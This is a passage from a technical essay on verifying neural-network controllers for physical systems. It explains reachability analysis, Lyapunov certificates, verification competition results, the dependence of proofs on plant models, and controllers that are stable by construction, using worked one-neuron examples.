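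Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, judge that semidefinite methods typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. They add that sum-of-squares programming, a related method, needs problems with a special structure, such as polynomials. They give no timings for either method and are promoting a competing tool, but the growth of the matrix makes their judgement about scaling plausible.

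### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set guaranteed to contain every possible next state. Repeating this gives a tube around all the paths the system could take from the starting set. If the tube never touches an obstacle, none of those paths can hit one.

The main difficulty is that the tube can become much wider than the paths inside it. Suppose x is between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next state is 1.2x − tanh(x). Then 1.2x is within 0.6 of zero and tanh(x) is within 0.463. If we ignore that both depend on the same x, the next state could be anywhere within 1.063 of zero, so the computed set more than doubles in width. The true set shrinks to within 0.138 of zero.

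We get a better bound by keeping track of the dependence. Over this range, tanh(x) stays within 0.015 of the line 0.924x, so the next state is within 0.015 of 0.276x and therefore within 0.153 of zero. This set lies inside the one we started from, which proves that the state never leaves the starting set. Linear bound propagation applies the same idea to each neuron and carries the resulting lines through the network.

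*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 control tasks on the same hardware. These are the times that three of the tools took on five problems.

| Problem | Plant states | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car for 5 s | 6 | 100 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
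| Bring a quadrotor to a set height within 5 s | 12 | 192 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Steer around an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Steer around an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | No proof | Not reported | No proof |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of starting positions and speeds was a hundred times narrower.

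None of the 12 tasks used a controller with more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Apart from its encoder, the Cassie policy is only slightly larger, but the robot's changing contact with the ground and the policy's two-second history make the problem much harder.

The docking problem has a small plant but was still hard to verify. Its equations of motion are linear, but the requirement limits the craft's speed according to its distance from the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squared coordinates, so the requirement is nonlinear in the states, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this. A cart-pole task was hard because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof takes 500 rounds, and each can widen the tube. CORA completed that proof in 227 seconds after the starting ranges had been cut to 40% of their original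 size.

Reachability tools can also refute a claim. All three tools in the table found a flight that broke the limits set for an airplane controller, each in under seven seconds.

### Verified Lyapunov functions

A reachability proof usually covers a fixed period, such as five seconds for the quadrotor. To prove convergence without a time limit, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step.

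For the one-neuron loop, V = |x| works. When x is positive, V decreases by tanh(x) − 0.2x at each step. Suppose a program has to prove that this decrease is positive for every x between 1 and 4. Over that range, tanh(x) is at least 0.761 and 0.2x is at most 0.8, which only shows that the decrease is at least −0.039. The program then splits the range at 2.5 and repeats the calculation. The decrease is at least 0.261 on the lower half and 0.186 on the upper half, so it is positive over the whole range.

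This procedure is called branch and bound. With these simple bounds it can't finish at x = 0, where the fall is zero, so verifiers often allow a small tolerance or exclude a small area around the target.

For a larger network, V may be a second network trained together with the controller. The engineer chooses a box of states and a level ρ. The verifier must show that every state in the box either has V ≥ ρ, and so lies outside the claimed region, or is followed by a state that is also in the box and whose V is lower by at least a fixed fraction.

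α,β-CROWN, the tool Li and colleagues describe, first looks for a counterexample by using the network's gradients to move states closer to breaking the condition. If it finds none, it uses linear bound propagation and then branch and bound, checking tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It may still run out of time without returning an answer.

Stability benchmarks remain small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a Lyapunov benchmark with six inputs and 275 parameters. Another benchmark contains safety certificates for nine control tasks, with two to six states and 1,000–4,000 parameters. The rules allowed at most six hours in total for each benchmark.

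The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the problems for that network concerned changes to particular images, while a stability proof has to cover a whole region of states, including states far from any that were recorded.

α,β-CROWN won the competition. Its team reports that a new technique, which discards parts of the region that need no further checking, can cut the time for Lyapunov problems by more than half.

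The reliability of a proof also depends on the program that produced it. In the main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from SobolBox, which relies on sampling, as well as five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. Some counterexamples violated the required property on one computer but not on another because of rounding. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

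### Why the proof still needs a model of the plant

The proofs for the one-neuron loop assumed that the plant's coefficient was exactly 1.2. The following can be proved when the plant is known less precisely.

| Coefficient | Largest disturbance per step | Safe starting values | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 exactly | None | Up to 4.99 | At zero |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | None | Up to 3.99 | At zero |
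| 1.2 exactly | 0.1 | Up to 4.49 | Within 0.13 of zero |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.1 | Up to 3.59 | Within 0.14 of zero |

The network is the same in every row, so studying its weights further would not show which row applies. The ranges have to come from identifying the plant and from outside knowledge about disturbances. The plant tests also have to cover the states in the proof, because an engineer who has only measured the plant near zero has little reason to trust a coefficient of 1.2 at x = 4.

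A timing error can matter just as much. If the motor responds one step late, the loop near zero becomes x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − x(t−1). Its poles have magnitude one, so the loop is on the edge of instability.

The competition produced a similar conflict. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its action every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as acting continuously and found a path that broke the requirement.

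Li and colleagues give a condition that allows for disturbances. Suppose V falls by at least a fraction κ at every step before the disturbance acts, and the disturbance then adds at most v to V. If v ≤ κρ, V can never rise above ρ. For the one-neuron loop with V = |x|, ρ = 3.99 and κ = 0.05, the disturbance can be as large as 0.19. The engineer can count the plant model's error as part of the disturbance if the size of that error has a known limit.

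Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, study when a network trained on a plant's data can serve as a model of the plant. They show how to choose a network large enough that a controller designed for the model also meets its requirement on the plant. This holds if the controller meets the requirement on the model with a margin, the model is accurate enough, and certain Lipschitz constants are known. The plant then meets the requirement without the margin.

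The plant in the 275-parameter Lyapunov benchmark is itself a small network, trained to imitate a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. A successful proof applies to this imitation. It would apply to an aircraft only with a limit on the difference between the two, which the benchmark does not provide.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

Engineers can avoid much of this checking by training only controllers that are guaranteed to be stable. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine an existing controller that already stabilises the plant with a trained network that reacts only to surprises, which are differences between sensor measurements and the predictions of a model of the plant.

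For example, suppose the plant is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where w is a disturbance, and the existing controller applies −x. The model predicts that the next state will be 1.2x(t) + u(t), so the prediction error is exactly w(t). This error doesn't depend on the action, so the network's output can't feed back into its input. Any stable network therefore leaves the loop stable, however strongly it responds.

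If the network read x directly, it would be part of a feedback loop, and a strong reaction to x could destabilise the loop. The small-gain theorem could still give a safe limit on how strongly the network reacts, but Barbara and colleagues point out that such limits are generally conservative.

The protection weakens if the model is wrong. If the real coefficient is 1.25, the surprise becomes w(t) + 0.05x(t), which depends on past actions. The gain from the network's output to x is 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, so the gain from its output to the next surprise is 0.067. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability only if the network's own gain is below 15. This limit is generous, but calculating it requires knowing the size of the model error.

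The trained part is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a network with memory that remains stable whatever values its parameters take, so standard training methods can adjust them freely. The full design is called a Youla-REN, after a classical result that expresses every stabilising controller for a linear plant in terms of one stable system.

Barbara and colleagues want the loop to be contracting, which is stronger than ordinary stability and means that two runs with the same inputs converge exponentially from any two starting states. The one-neuron loop is not contracting, because runs that start at 4 and 6 separate. Even the Youla-REN can lose this property when unknown disturbances act on a nonlinear plant whose sensors don't measure the whole state. The design then guarantees a weaker property, in which the loop still responds to known commands in a contracting way and disturbances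 cause only bounded deviations.

Barbara and colleagues report strong performance on simulated reinforcement-learning tasks, including tasks with uncertain plants and with rewards that do not encourage stability. They also prove that, for some classes of plant, the design includes every controller that makes the loop contracting and limits how strongly the loop responds to its inputs.

However, contraction excludes some controllers that work well. The chaotic walkers that earned high rewards in simulation are not contracting, because their nearby paths separate. Even a regular gait can fail to contract, because two copies of a robot that start half a step apart may stay half a step apart unless a shared clock sets their rhythm.

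The method also assumes that a stabilising controller exists. If the motor in the example can't supply more than 1 in either direction, no controller can bring this plant back from 5.1, as the discussion of stability margins showed. The boundary near 5 then comes from the plant, and no controller could recover from much further out than the single neuron does.

A less restrictive option is to train an ordinary network so that it is easy to verify. For the obstacle task in the competition table, robust training adjusted the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points, which cut CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Li and colleagues trained controllers using the verifier's bounds. Their controller for a simulated quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

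### Ranking neurons

The weights can also help researchers describe a controller without proving anything about it. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) proposes ranking neurons by controllability and observability, two ideas from control theory. Here, controllability means how strongly a small change in the network's input affects a neuron, and observability means how strongly a small change in the neuron affects the output.

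Near one chosen input, let the matrix B contain the sensitivity of the neurons' activity to the input, and let C contain the sensitivity of the output to that activity. Moon calculates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of BBᵀCᵀC. Each eigenvector is a pattern of activity across the neurons. A large eigenvalue means that the input easily produces the pattern and that the pattern strongly affects the output. A neuron scores highly if it plays a large part in such patterns. Moon suggests low-ranking patterns as candidates for pruning.

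In the one-neuron loop, pruning on this basis would be a serious mistake. The neuron's sensitivity to its input is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, where tanh has levelled off. The method would therefore treat the neuron as nearly irrelevant there, even though only its output of −0.995 brings the state back from 3. Deleting the neuron, or freezing its output at that value, would make the loop diverge.

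The ranking has another weakness when the network has only one input. B is then a single column, and the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is B itself, so the ranking depends only on how strongly each neuron responds to the input. A neuron that responds strongly but has no effect on the output could come first.

Moon demonstrates the method on networks with four and six hidden neurons and presents it as a starting point for others to extend. Each calculation describes small changes around one operating point and doesn't include the plant, so it can't certify the control loop. The method might still help an engineer decide which neurons to examine or disturb in an experiment.

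### Which claims need the weights?

The weights add little to a claim about how often a robot fails. Three thousand representative trials without a failure support the same conclusion about its failure rate for a network of any size, and current verifiers could not handle the largest networks. The weights matter for claims about every state in a region, because tests alone can't exclude a failure between the tested points.

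A manufacturer could support some of these claims without releasing the weights. If it disclosed only that the one-neuron controller has a Lipschitz constant of 1, an exact plant model and about 15 well-chosen queries would be enough to prove that every starting value up to 4 ends up within 0.15 of zero. This works because the controller has only one input. For a controller with dozens of inputs, the manufacturer would do better to run a verifier itself and publish the result with the plant model and error limits it assumed. Outsiders could then test those limits on the real robot.

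Barbara and colleagues argue for building stability into the controller from the start, because certifying a black-box network afterwards is usually difficult or impossible. This approach seems right for a new controller with a modest number of sensors and a good plant model. It is much harder to apply to a policy that works from camera images, because the plant model would have to predict the images.

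When a policy network is large, it may be more practical to leave it unverified and limit its influence. A small controller with a stability proof keeps the robot stable, and the large network may adjust that controller's actions only by an amount that the proof allows. The tighter the limit, the less the robot can benefit from what the network has learned.
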